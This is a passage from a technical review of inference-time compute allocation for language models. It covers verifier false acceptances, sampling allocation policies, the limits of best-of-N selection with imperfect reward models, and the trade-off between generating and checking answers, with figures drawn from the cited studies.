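Stroebl and colleagues also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. The ceiling depends on each problem's f, so an average error rate isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose every problem has a pass rate of 0.05 and τ is 0.9. If f is 5% on every problem, the ceiling is 49%. If f is 50% on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 5%, but the ceiling is 91%, because unlimited attempts would eventually solve every problem with sound tests.

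Real test suites can be closer to the second case. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for programming contests and found that the public tests had a false acceptance rate of zero on most problems and a high rate on a few. The average rate therefore makes such a verifier look worse than it is, unless its false acceptances fall on the problems that need the most attempts.

### False acceptances and stronger policies

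The false acceptance rate depends on the model being sampled as well as the verifier. Iyengar measured it for 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rate rose with the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 17 models and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail immediately, whereas a strong model's are nearly right.

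This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two papers use the term differently. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. Suppose Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time on some task and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program. With the false acceptance rates above, 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

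Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers to MATH problems from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a fixed score threshold, 16 of them accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than the weaker model's. When Iyengar instead set the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the stronger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

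A developer can fix this for a reward model by recalibrating the threshold whenever the policy changes. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to improve the tests instead. In both cases, an error rate measured on one model is weak evidence of the verifier's error rate on a later model.

### Why allocation stops mattering

False acceptances also reduce what a developer can gain by choosing which problems to attempt first. Bae repeated the Thompson Sampling experiments on four hard workloads, adding simulated verifier errors without giving the policies any information about them. A problem still left the pool once the verifier accepted an answer. The table shows Thompson Sampling's gain over round-robin, in percentage points, when it used past runs and the budget was 16 attempts per problem.

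| Workload | No errors | 1% false acceptances | 2% | 5% | 20% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The gain fell by about 40% when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and it nearly vanished at 5%. Rejecting 20% of correct answers had little effect on the gain. False rejections lowered the number of problems solved, by up to about four points for round-robin. But they act like a slightly lower pass rate on every problem, so knowing which problems are solvable remains just as useful.

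False acceptances explain the 5% column because they remove hopeless problems from the pool, and Thompson Sampling's advantage comes from leaving those problems until last. When the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, it accepts one for a hopeless problem after 20 attempts on average, and the problem leaves the pool. A budget of 16 attempts per problem is therefore almost enough to get an accepted answer for every problem. Once the budget is enough, every policy works on every problem until the verifier accepts an answer, so the order makes no difference.

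The five-problem example, with pass rates from 0.9 to 0.002, shows the same thing. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, getting an accepted answer on all five problems takes about 37 attempts on average. About 3.3 of those answers are correct on average, whatever order the attempts are made in, and a larger budget cannot raise that number. With a perfect verifier, a developer who knew the pass rates would solve 3.4 problems on average in 20 attempts, and could solve more with further attempts.

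Bae shows that if f is the same for every problem, a developer who knows the pass rates should still attempt the problems in order of pass rate, starting with the highest. An attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability τp, and ranking the problems by τp gives the same order as ranking them by p.

For a given workload, the remaining gain depends almost entirely on the product of the false acceptance rate and the number of attempts per problem. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, Bae calculates that half of the greatest possible gain remains when this product is about 0.25. To keep that half, the false acceptance rate must fall as attempts increase, from 6% with 4 attempts per problem to 1.6% with 16 and 0.4% with 64.

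Counting only correct answers leaves out much of the harm that false acceptances cause under round-robin. With Pythia-1.4B, round-robin solved 12.7% of the problems at a 5% false acceptance rate, not far below the 14.6% it solved without verifier errors. But it also submitted wrong answers to 79% of the problems, about six for every correct answer, and it would otherwise have left most of those problems blank. On the other workloads, it submitted wrong answers to between 62% and 79% of the problems.

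Good test suites avoid most of this problem. Iyengar simulated sequential allocation on programming-contest problems, using the measured error rates of their public tests, which rarely accept wrong programs. Stopping at the first accepted program and moving the saved budget to unsolved problems raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the best plan set in advance using a pilot. Most of the gain came from stopping early. It was small because none of the models ever solved most of the problems.

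### Reward models on hard problems

Bae also replaced the simulated errors with scores from real reward models. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted MATH and GPQA problems that it solved less than 30% of the time, and past runs of Llama-3.1-70B guided the allocation. Bae set each reward model's acceptance threshold on half the problems so that it accepted either 1% or 5% of wrong answers. The budget was two attempts per problem, because round-robin would have solved 90% to 98% of the problems with 16 attempts and a perfect verifier.

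AUROC is a standard measure of how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so chance is 0.5. On GPQA questions with pass rates below 20%, all nine reward models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52. On equally hard MATH problems, a process reward model from the Qwen family reached 0.76, and the next best model reached 0.60.

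A verifier at chance level accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so τ = f. The ceiling a/s then reduces to p, so unlimited sampling does no better than submitting the first attempt. The GPQA results are close to this case. With the ArmoRM reward model and the 5% threshold, round-robin got correct answers on 1.0% of the questions and accepted wrong ones on 7.8%. About 11% of the accepted answers were therefore correct, while the policy's average pass rate on these questions was 12%.

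The results on the 173 hard MATH problems were better:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Solved by round-robin | Wrong answer submitted | Gain from Thompson Sampling, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 25.6% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Qwen process reward model | 1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| Qwen process reward model | 5% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| InternLM2 reward model | 1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.2 |
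| InternLM2 reward model | 5% | 2.1% | 8.2% | 0.9 |

The Qwen model kept roughly half the gain available with a perfect verifier, but the evidence for this is weak because the 95% interval for the 1.7-point gain runs from −0.1 to 3.5. The choice of verifier mattered much more than the allocation. Replacing the Qwen model with a perfect verifier would have solved another 13% of the problems at the 5% threshold, several times what Thompson Sampling added.

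False rejections caused most of that shortfall. Keeping false acceptances to 1% meant rejecting 85% of correct answers with the Qwen model and 98% with the InternLM2 model. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm in the simulations, but at these much higher rates, too few correct answers are accepted for allocation to help much. A looser threshold accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. With 16 attempts per problem and the 5% threshold, round-robin with the Qwen model solved 46% of the hard MATH problems and submitted wrong answers to another 38%. Thompson Sampling did no better than round-robin.

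## Picking the highest reward-model score from a growing pool

Systems that use a reward model often have no score threshold for accepting an answer and instead return the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N). When a verifier accepts or rejects answers, extra attempts raise the success rate toward the precision ceiling and never lower it. Best-of-N can improve at first and then get worse as N grows, because the winner of a larger pool tends to come from higher in the score range.

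### Why only the top scores matter

For best-of-N to succeed, a correct answer must outscore every other answer in the pool. Iyengar writes the probability of this as

N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)],

where Y is the score of a random correct answer and H(Y) is the probability that a new answer, right or wrong, scores lower than Y. Any of the N answers could be the winner, which is where the factor N comes from. For large N, H(Y)^(N−1) is close to zero unless Y is near the top of the range. Success therefore tends to the share of correct answers among the very highest scores.

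Suppose that 1,000 typical answers to a problem fall into three score bands, with ties broken at random:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Middle | 498 | 92 | 84% |
| High | 2 | 8 | 20% |

Wrong answers are less common than correct ones, but their scores have a heavier upper tail. Best-of-N succeeds 60% of the time with one sample and peaks at 81% with five. Its success rate then falls to 44% with 100 samples and eventually to 20%. This reward model's AUROC is 0.78, so an ordinary ranking test would not reveal how badly it does at large N.

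The same scores work better with a pass mark. If the system accepts every answer in the middle and high bands and picks one of them at random, success rises to 83% and stays there. But if the ten highest-scoring answers had all been correct, best-of-N would have approached 100%. As Iyengar notes, which method has the higher limit depends on the upper tails of the score distributions.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of the policy's answers by score about half the time. They prove that best-of-N performance can decline as N grows only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises. They also show that a defect confined to the top 1% of answers can change the success rate by at most about N percentage points. As with false acceptances, a test with two or three samples would barely detect such a defect.

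### How the tails compete

Gui and colleagues first treat each score as the answer's true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on the quality. The long-run result then depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

- With normally distributed errors, best-of-N keeps improving toward the best possible quality.
- With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, it levels off at a point above the policy's average.
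- With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, it eventually returns to the policy's average, because an extreme score is then almost certainly the result of an extreme error.

If the reward model's errors are larger on bad answers than on good ones, best-of-N can do worse than picking an answer at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study answers that are either right or wrong. A second sample helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large N, the result depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the one with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, even if its mean is lower. That gives four patterns as N grows:

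| | Correct answers vary more | Wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Success rises | Success rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Success falls, then rises | Success falls |

Yano and colleagues call the top-right case reward hacking. They estimate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one as

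exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. If the means are 3 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, this comes to 90.

The estimate leaves out the pass rate and is only a rough guide to the best N. For the same two score distributions, Iyengar's formula gives these success rates:

| Samples | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.05 | Pass rate 0.05, perfect verifier |
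|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 22% | 40% |
| 30 | 85% | 27% | 79% |
| 100 | 78% | 22% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 6% | 100% |

The success rate peaks at about 10 samples for the easier problem and about 30 for the harder one, so it makes sense to give the harder problem more samples, up to about 30. But its success rate never gets much above a quarter, and with 1,000 samples it is hardly higher than with one.

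### How often more samples hurt

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-policy pairs from Brown and colleagues' collection, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each pair. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger variance. This combination leads to reward hacking if the scores are normally distributed.

Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With a small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% with 32 samples to 37.3% with 8,192. Accuracy on the cases the researchers identified as reward hacking fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. With three other reward models, accuracy also rose slowly overall and fell on the hacking cases.

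The 71% figure probably overstates the risk. The decline may begin only after more samples than anyone would draw. Many of the score distributions also had a long lower tail, so some of the extra variance among wrong answers came from answers with unusually low scores, which are never selected.

They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two normal curves to a problem's scores and treats the higher curve as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the lower curve is wider and the estimated crossover has passed. With a limit of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the compute for these four reward models and changed overall accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 points. Its main benefit is saving compute, since it recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on the hacking cases.

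Gui and colleagues looked for declines in accuracy using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. All six were on the programming tasks in MBPP+. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 points by 32. Three other reward models did 7.6 to 17.1 points worse with 32 samples than with one, including Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the four models.

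Failures were therefore rare in this collection, though we can't tell from 32 answers per prompt what would happen with thousands. In a separate competition math test with 256 answers per problem, none of the reward models had a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answer, the best number of answers to choose from fell from 64 to 4. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format did not cause a clear decline, so the change of format may have been partly responsible for the drop.

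### When best-of-N is provably suboptimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on best-of-N that don't depend on a particular score distribution. They measure the reward model by ε, its root-mean-square error on the policy's own answers. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true quality compared with a better policy is at most

C/N + ε√N.

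The coverage coefficient C is large if the policy rarely produces the answers that the better policy would give. Drawing more samples reduces the first term because the pool is more likely to include a good answer, but it increases the second because the reward model has more chances to overrate a bad one.

Choosing N to balance the two terms gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) for a fixed C. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general for any N, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall of order ε. If the error ε is 0.01, the two shortfalls are roughly 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

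An alternative called InferenceTimePessimism also draws N answers but doesn't always submit the one with the highest score. It calculates a threshold from the scores, discards answers below it, and goes through the rest, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Raising a setting called β makes the method more cautious by lowering the threshold, so more answers have a chance and a rare answer with an inflated score is less likely to be chosen. For a fixed β, the guaranteed level of quality doesn't fall as N grows.

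The experiments used 8,192 samples and a small policy, Phi-3-Mini. On grade-school math with the weakest reward model, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better on the same task, raising accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, compared with 12.0% and 12.4% for the new method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers used its best β but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

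Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because every answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal if N is well chosen. If the better policy is the original one restricted to its correct answers, C is 1/p. The recommended N then grows roughly as 1/p, and the bound on the shortfall from reward-model errors grows roughly as ε/√p. With the same ε, a harder problem with a tenth of the pass rate needs about ten times as many samples, and its bound is about three times as large.

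### What a better reward model buys

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) also finds a finite best N, in a model simple enough to solve with formulas. The policy's answers are numbers, and the reward is higher the closer an answer is to the judge's estimate. Suppose the policy's answers are spread around 9, the true value is 10 and the judge's estimate is 12. The highest-reward answer tends to be near 10 among a few samples and almost exactly 12 among very many, so the error first falls and then rises as N grows.

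If the judge's estimate is exactly right, the average squared error falls as 1/k² for k samples. Halder and Pehlevan use this case to compare drawing more samples with collecting more training data. They conclude that the advantage of sampling shrinks as the task gets harder, which in their model means that the data are noisier. The squared error still falls as 1/k² on noisier tasks, but extra training data becomes more valuable. The result assumes a perfect judge and treats difficulty as noise in the training data, so it doesn't establish how to divide samples between problems with different pass rates.

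They also tested the general pattern with language models on grade-school math. With Mistral-7B as the judge and a simple prompt, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With a Qwen process reward model, which they consider nearly ideal for this task, the error kept falling almost steadily as the number of samples grew.

Training the reward model on more human comparisons should postpone the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much this helps. Earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023 had found that true reward first rises with the square root of K and then stalls or declines. K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the system away from the policy's usual answers. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 for 8,192 samples. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable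 gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds log M, further sampling can't raise the achievable gain unless there is also more data. The return on data is slow too. Ignoring constants, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. For each training set, they recorded the highest true reward at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so those results hardly distinguish the two. √M explained only 80.3%. Since the large model supplied the "true" reward, the tests don't cover errors it shares with the small ones.

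### What this means for a shared budget

If an allocation rule aims to maximise reward-model scores, there is always a reason to draw more samples, because the expected best score rises with the number of samples. Raman and colleagues, for example, evaluate their AdaBoN method by the reward it achieves. On hard prompts, the extra samples can raise the score while making the selected answer worse.

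Splitting a budget of 200 samples equally between the two problems with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05 solves 1.00 problems on average. Giving 10 samples to the easier problem and 190 to the harder one solves 1.05, but only because the easier problem is more likely to be solved with fewer samples. The harder one's chance of being solved drops from 22% to 17%, even though its highest reward-model score rises on average. Giving them 10 and 30 samples and leaving the other 160 unused solves 1.14. With a perfect verifier, leaving samples unused would never increase the average number solved.

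Rules that favour prompts with a wide upper tail of scores can favour the wrong ones. The tail can be wide because the top answers are really better or because the reward model is overrating some of them, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a limit on N. Their predictions were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.36.

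Labelled answers work much better. Gui and colleagues used half the prompts to choose a sample limit for each combination that looked risky, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six combinations with bad tails, but by only 0.9 points on average across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as their tail measure did (AUROC 0.97 versus 0.98). A developer with a few hundred labelled answers can therefore screen for the worst cases before an allocation rule sends many samples to hard prompts.

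### Using approximate scores to guide a search

An imperfect reward model can be more useful while the policy is writing a solution than after it finishes. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 70% of the time. Only about one in 1,250 complete attempts will then succeed. If the reward model can recognise bad steps as they appear, the system can drop the partial solutions that contain them and continue the promising ones.

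*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyses one such method, sequential Monte Carlo. The system writes many partial solutions in parallel. After each step, it compares each solution's new reward-model score with its previous one. It copies solutions whose scores have risen, drops many whose scores have fallen, and extends those that remain.

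The accuracy this requires depends on the number of steps, T. Ideally, the score of a partial solution equals the average score of its possible continuations one step later. The gap between the two is the Bellman error. Zhu and Lu prove that if the relative Bellman error is at most of order 1/T at every step, the work grows only as a power of T instead of exponentially. They also prove that avoiding exponential growth in general requires errors about this small, because errors can compound from step to step. Over 100 steps, errors of 1% multiply to a factor of at most about 2.7, while errors of 10% can multiply to a factor of nearly 14,000.

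For long problems that the policy rarely solves in one attempt, guided search may therefore use compute better than a larger pool of finished answers. But the theorem takes the final score as given. It shows that approximate step scores are enough to find solutions with high final scores, and those solutions can still be wrong if the final score is inaccurate. The beam search in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* probably ran into this problem on easy questions.

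## Splitting a budget between solving and checking

A system that writes S answers and has a judge check each one V times needs S × V checks in total, and every check uses compute that could have gone into writing more answers.

Suppose a problem has a pass rate of 10% and a budget of 40 units of compute, and each solution or check uses one unit. A check is one call to a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The system accepts an answer if most of its checks accept it, then submits one of the accepted answers at random.

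| Judge calls per answer | Answers | Chance that one is correct | Verified success, independent calls | Verified success, calls that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 65% | 42% | 29% |
| 9 | 4 | 34% | 33% | 22% |

Checking each answer with three judge calls instead of one halves the number of answers that a fixed budget covers. If the judge's errors are independent, this is worthwhile because the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 31% to 49%. Nine calls raise it to 85%, but they leave budget for so few answers that two times out of three none of them is correct. If repeated calls on an answer always return the first verdict, the extra calls waste budget. Real judges fall between these extremes because they often repeat their mistakes.

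The best split also depends on the budget. With 400 units and independent verifier calls, the system solves the problem 84% of the time using nine calls per answer, compared with 49% using three and 31% using one. Even with nine calls on each, the budget covers 40 answers, which almost always include a correct one. More answers would add little, while better checking still raises the precision ceiling.

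### Judge calls against majority voting

Majority voting needs no checks, so it can spend the whole budget on solutions. Singhi and colleagues compared it with a generative verifier on 128 MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and a version of the same model, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, judged them. The system averaged each solution's scores across all its checks and submitted the solution with the highest average.

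With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each check is about twice as long as a solution, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times takes about 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. At equal compute, voting did better on small budgets. The verifier needed about 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, or about five problems.

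Singhi and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, other models and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. In the table, compute is relative to voting.

| Policy and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
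| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as judge | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The pattern was the same everywhere, but the verifier's eventual gain over voting was larger on harder problems. On the hardest of the five MATH levels, the verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. Voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems. These gains appeared at budgets where the verifier was already ahead, so they don't justify using it for hard problems on a small budget. On AIME 2024, voting reached its best result with a sixteenth of the compute the verifier needed to match it.

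The reasoning model had the lowest ratios in the table, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem. Better verifiers could make checking worthwhile at smaller budgets, since on MATH the fine-tuned Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt.

#### How the best split grows with the budget

For each budget C, Singhi and colleagues looked for the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution that together solved the most problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, there should therefore be about five times as many solutions and three times as many checks of each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. For all three models, both numbers should grow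 with the budget, but the number of solutions should grow faster.

#### Making each judge call go further

Developers can avoid some checks by grouping solutions that reach the same answer. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives the verifier one solution for each distinct answer. If 20 solutions contain five distinct answers, this takes five checks instead of 20. The paper compares verification with voting on the same four solutions. This is a fair test of selection, but it doesn't show whether using the checking compute to generate more solutions would have worked better.

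Another option is to compare solutions with each other. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, which is too many to judge in most systems. *$V_1$* (2026) uses a limited number of calls on the pairs likely to be most informative, and the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10 in each call. This beat scoring solutions one at a time when both methods had the same total budget for solutions and judge calls.

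### Reward models at equal cost

A reward model that scores each answer in one pass uses so little compute that it barely reduces the number of solutions the budget allows. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model of this kind with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated the solutions.

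Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem with the reward model added 2% to the compute used to write them, partly because the model read only the final write-up and not the long reasoning before it. Having Heimdall write one check of each solution added more than 150%. On a single GPU, writing the solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them took less than 2 seconds, and having Heimdall check each one twice took 57 minutes.

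The reward model was less useful when it chose the answer alone. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 32 solutions each.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest reward-model score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by scores | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

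On the three math tests, submitting the highest-scoring answer was worse than voting. Combining votes and scores was better than either. The last method takes the average score of the solutions that reach an answer and subtracts

0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the total number of solutions and n is the number that reach this answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. A single overrated solution therefore has little chance of winning.

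At equal compute, this combination beat Heimdall until the budget per problem reached the compute needed to generate about 35 solutions, or 22.5 minutes when the budget was measured in time. Beyond these points, the pool was so large that more solutions added little, and two written checks per solution gave better results. The crossover is specific to this policy, these verifiers and AIME 2025.

Montgomery and colleagues emphasise a 15.3% advantage at a limit of 13.8 minutes, but the comparison is very lopsided. According to their timings, the generative system has just enough time to write one solution and check it twice, so checking can't change the submitted answer. The other system can write and score 16 solutions in the same time. At 15.7 minutes, when the generative system has time for about four solutions, the advantage falls to 2.8%.

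Reward models can use even less compute. *HSRM* (2026) describes one that reads the hidden states the policy has already computed while writing. On grade-school math with the larger policies, it matched a 7-billion-parameter process reward model while using roughly 100,000 times less compute per answer. In the system that Montgomery and colleagues tested, scoring took only 2% of the compute, so removing it would save little. The saving would matter far more for a small policy, because reading a solution with a 7-billion-parameter model takes several times as much compute as writing it with a 1-billion-parameter one.

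### Choosing the split from a pilot

Since the best split depends on the policy, the judge and the budget, Iyengar proposes measuring it on a small labelled sample. The planning method, called SPLIT, works in three steps:

1. The policy writes 32 answers to each problem in a pilot set, and the developer records which are correct and how the judges rule on them.
2. For each possible number of judge calls, the planner works out how many answers the budget allows and predicts the success rate from the pilot data.
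3. It uses the split with the highest prediction on new problems.

In the main test, each judge call went to one of eight language models at random and used as much of the budget as writing an answer. The planner could use one, three, five or nine calls per answer and take the majority verdict. Budgets ran from 16 to 1,024 units per problem. The table shows each rule's regret, which is how many percentage points it fell below the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

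| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent judge calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |

One judge call per answer was nearly optimal on MATH-500, where the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. On GPQA, extra calls improved selection, and stopping at one lowered the score by 2.6 points. But always making nine calls was worse, because it left too few answers to choose from. At the smallest budget, making nine calls per answer leaves room for only one answer, compared with eight at one call each.

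The exponents from Singhi and colleagues did as well as the planner on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Iyengar had to adapt them to different judges and assume they started from one call at the smallest budget. The GPQA result therefore shows that the exponents don't transfer reliably, but it doesn't contradict the original experiment.

#### Why rough predictions are enough

The planner can predict success rates badly and still choose well, because it only needs to rank the splits. If it overestimates every split's success rate by 10 points, it still picks the best one. Its regret can't exceed the prediction error for the split it chose minus the error for the best split. In a test on programming contests, the largest prediction errors averaged 3 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while regret was 0.2 to 1.2 points.

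The budgets exclude the pilot, which takes a lot of compute. Half of MATH-500 is 250 problems, so 32 answers to each makes 8,000 answers, all of which need labels and judge verdicts. A developer with thousands of similar problems can spread this compute across them, but for a few hundred problems the pilot could use more than the better split saves. The pilot's problems also have to resemble the later ones, and the policy has to be the same. The best split could also change if each judge call took more or less compute, though the planner can account for this.

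#### Choosing an acceptance threshold

The planner can also choose how strict the verifier should be. On SWE-Bench Verified, where Iyengar found that filtering single runs of a coding agent did harm, always discarding fixes rated below 0.5 had an average regret of 2.6 points over 1 to 16 runs per issue. Submitting a random run without a verifier had a regret of 3.6. The best version of the planner reduced regret to 0.3 by changing the threshold with the number of runs. With this verifier, however, submitting the highest-rated fix beat every threshold whenever there were at least two runs.

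### How often to check a partial solution

A process reward model can check a solution while the policy is still generating it. Frequent checks catch errors early, but each one uses compute. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, using a version of beam search that checks only every g steps. After each check, the system extends the surviving solutions by g − 1 steps without branching, then generates several alternative next steps for each. Setting g to 1 gives ordinary beam search.

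Suppose solutions have 12 steps and the system keeps 16 partial solutions, with four alternatives for each. Ordinary beam search writes 768 steps and checks each one. With g = 3, the system writes 384 steps and makes 256 checks. Much of the reduction in compute comes from writing fewer steps, because the system drops weak solutions before extending them.

On MATH-500, a strong math model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) reached about 88% accuracy with a check every three steps (g = 3), slightly more than ordinary beam search achieved with four times the compute. A weaker general model, Llama-3.2-3B, did best with a check at every step. Less frequent checks generally worked better with larger budgets. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) claims that larger budgets favour more frequent checks, but its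 argument confuses difficulty with the pass rate.

The evidence on whether harder problems need more frequent checks is mixed. On harder MATH problems, accuracy fell sooner as checks became less frequent, and the two hardest levels often needed a check every one or two steps. On AIME problems, which are harder still, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME may need broader exploration, or that the reward model's step scores may be less reliable on those problems. If the scores are less reliable, checking more often on the hardest problems would mostly give the system more chances to drop a good solution.

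They then chose g separately for each difficulty level and budget, and reported gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, with more than 52% less compute. The 3.6-point gain was measured with g chosen on the test problems themselves. With g chosen on separate problems, the gain was at most 3.2 points over best-of-N and 0.9 points over a more diverse form of beam search. The saving in compute is the stronger result, since the versions tuned on separate problems still used roughly 40% to 54% less.

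Developers can also skip checks on steps that are unlikely to need them. In a test from *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), checking everything took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Filtering out unsuitable steps and ranking the rest before checking reduced this to 54 calls and raised accuracy to 51.8%. Even frequent checks can save compute overall when the verifier is much smaller than the policy. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that using two verifiers of 19 million parameters each gives a net saving because the system writes less text.

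### Deciding which answers get the expensive check

Many systems have both a reward model that uses little compute and a trusted verifier that uses much more, such as a long test suite. These systems can use the reward model's scores to choose which answers to verify. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out the best way to do this when the system must continue until an answer passes.

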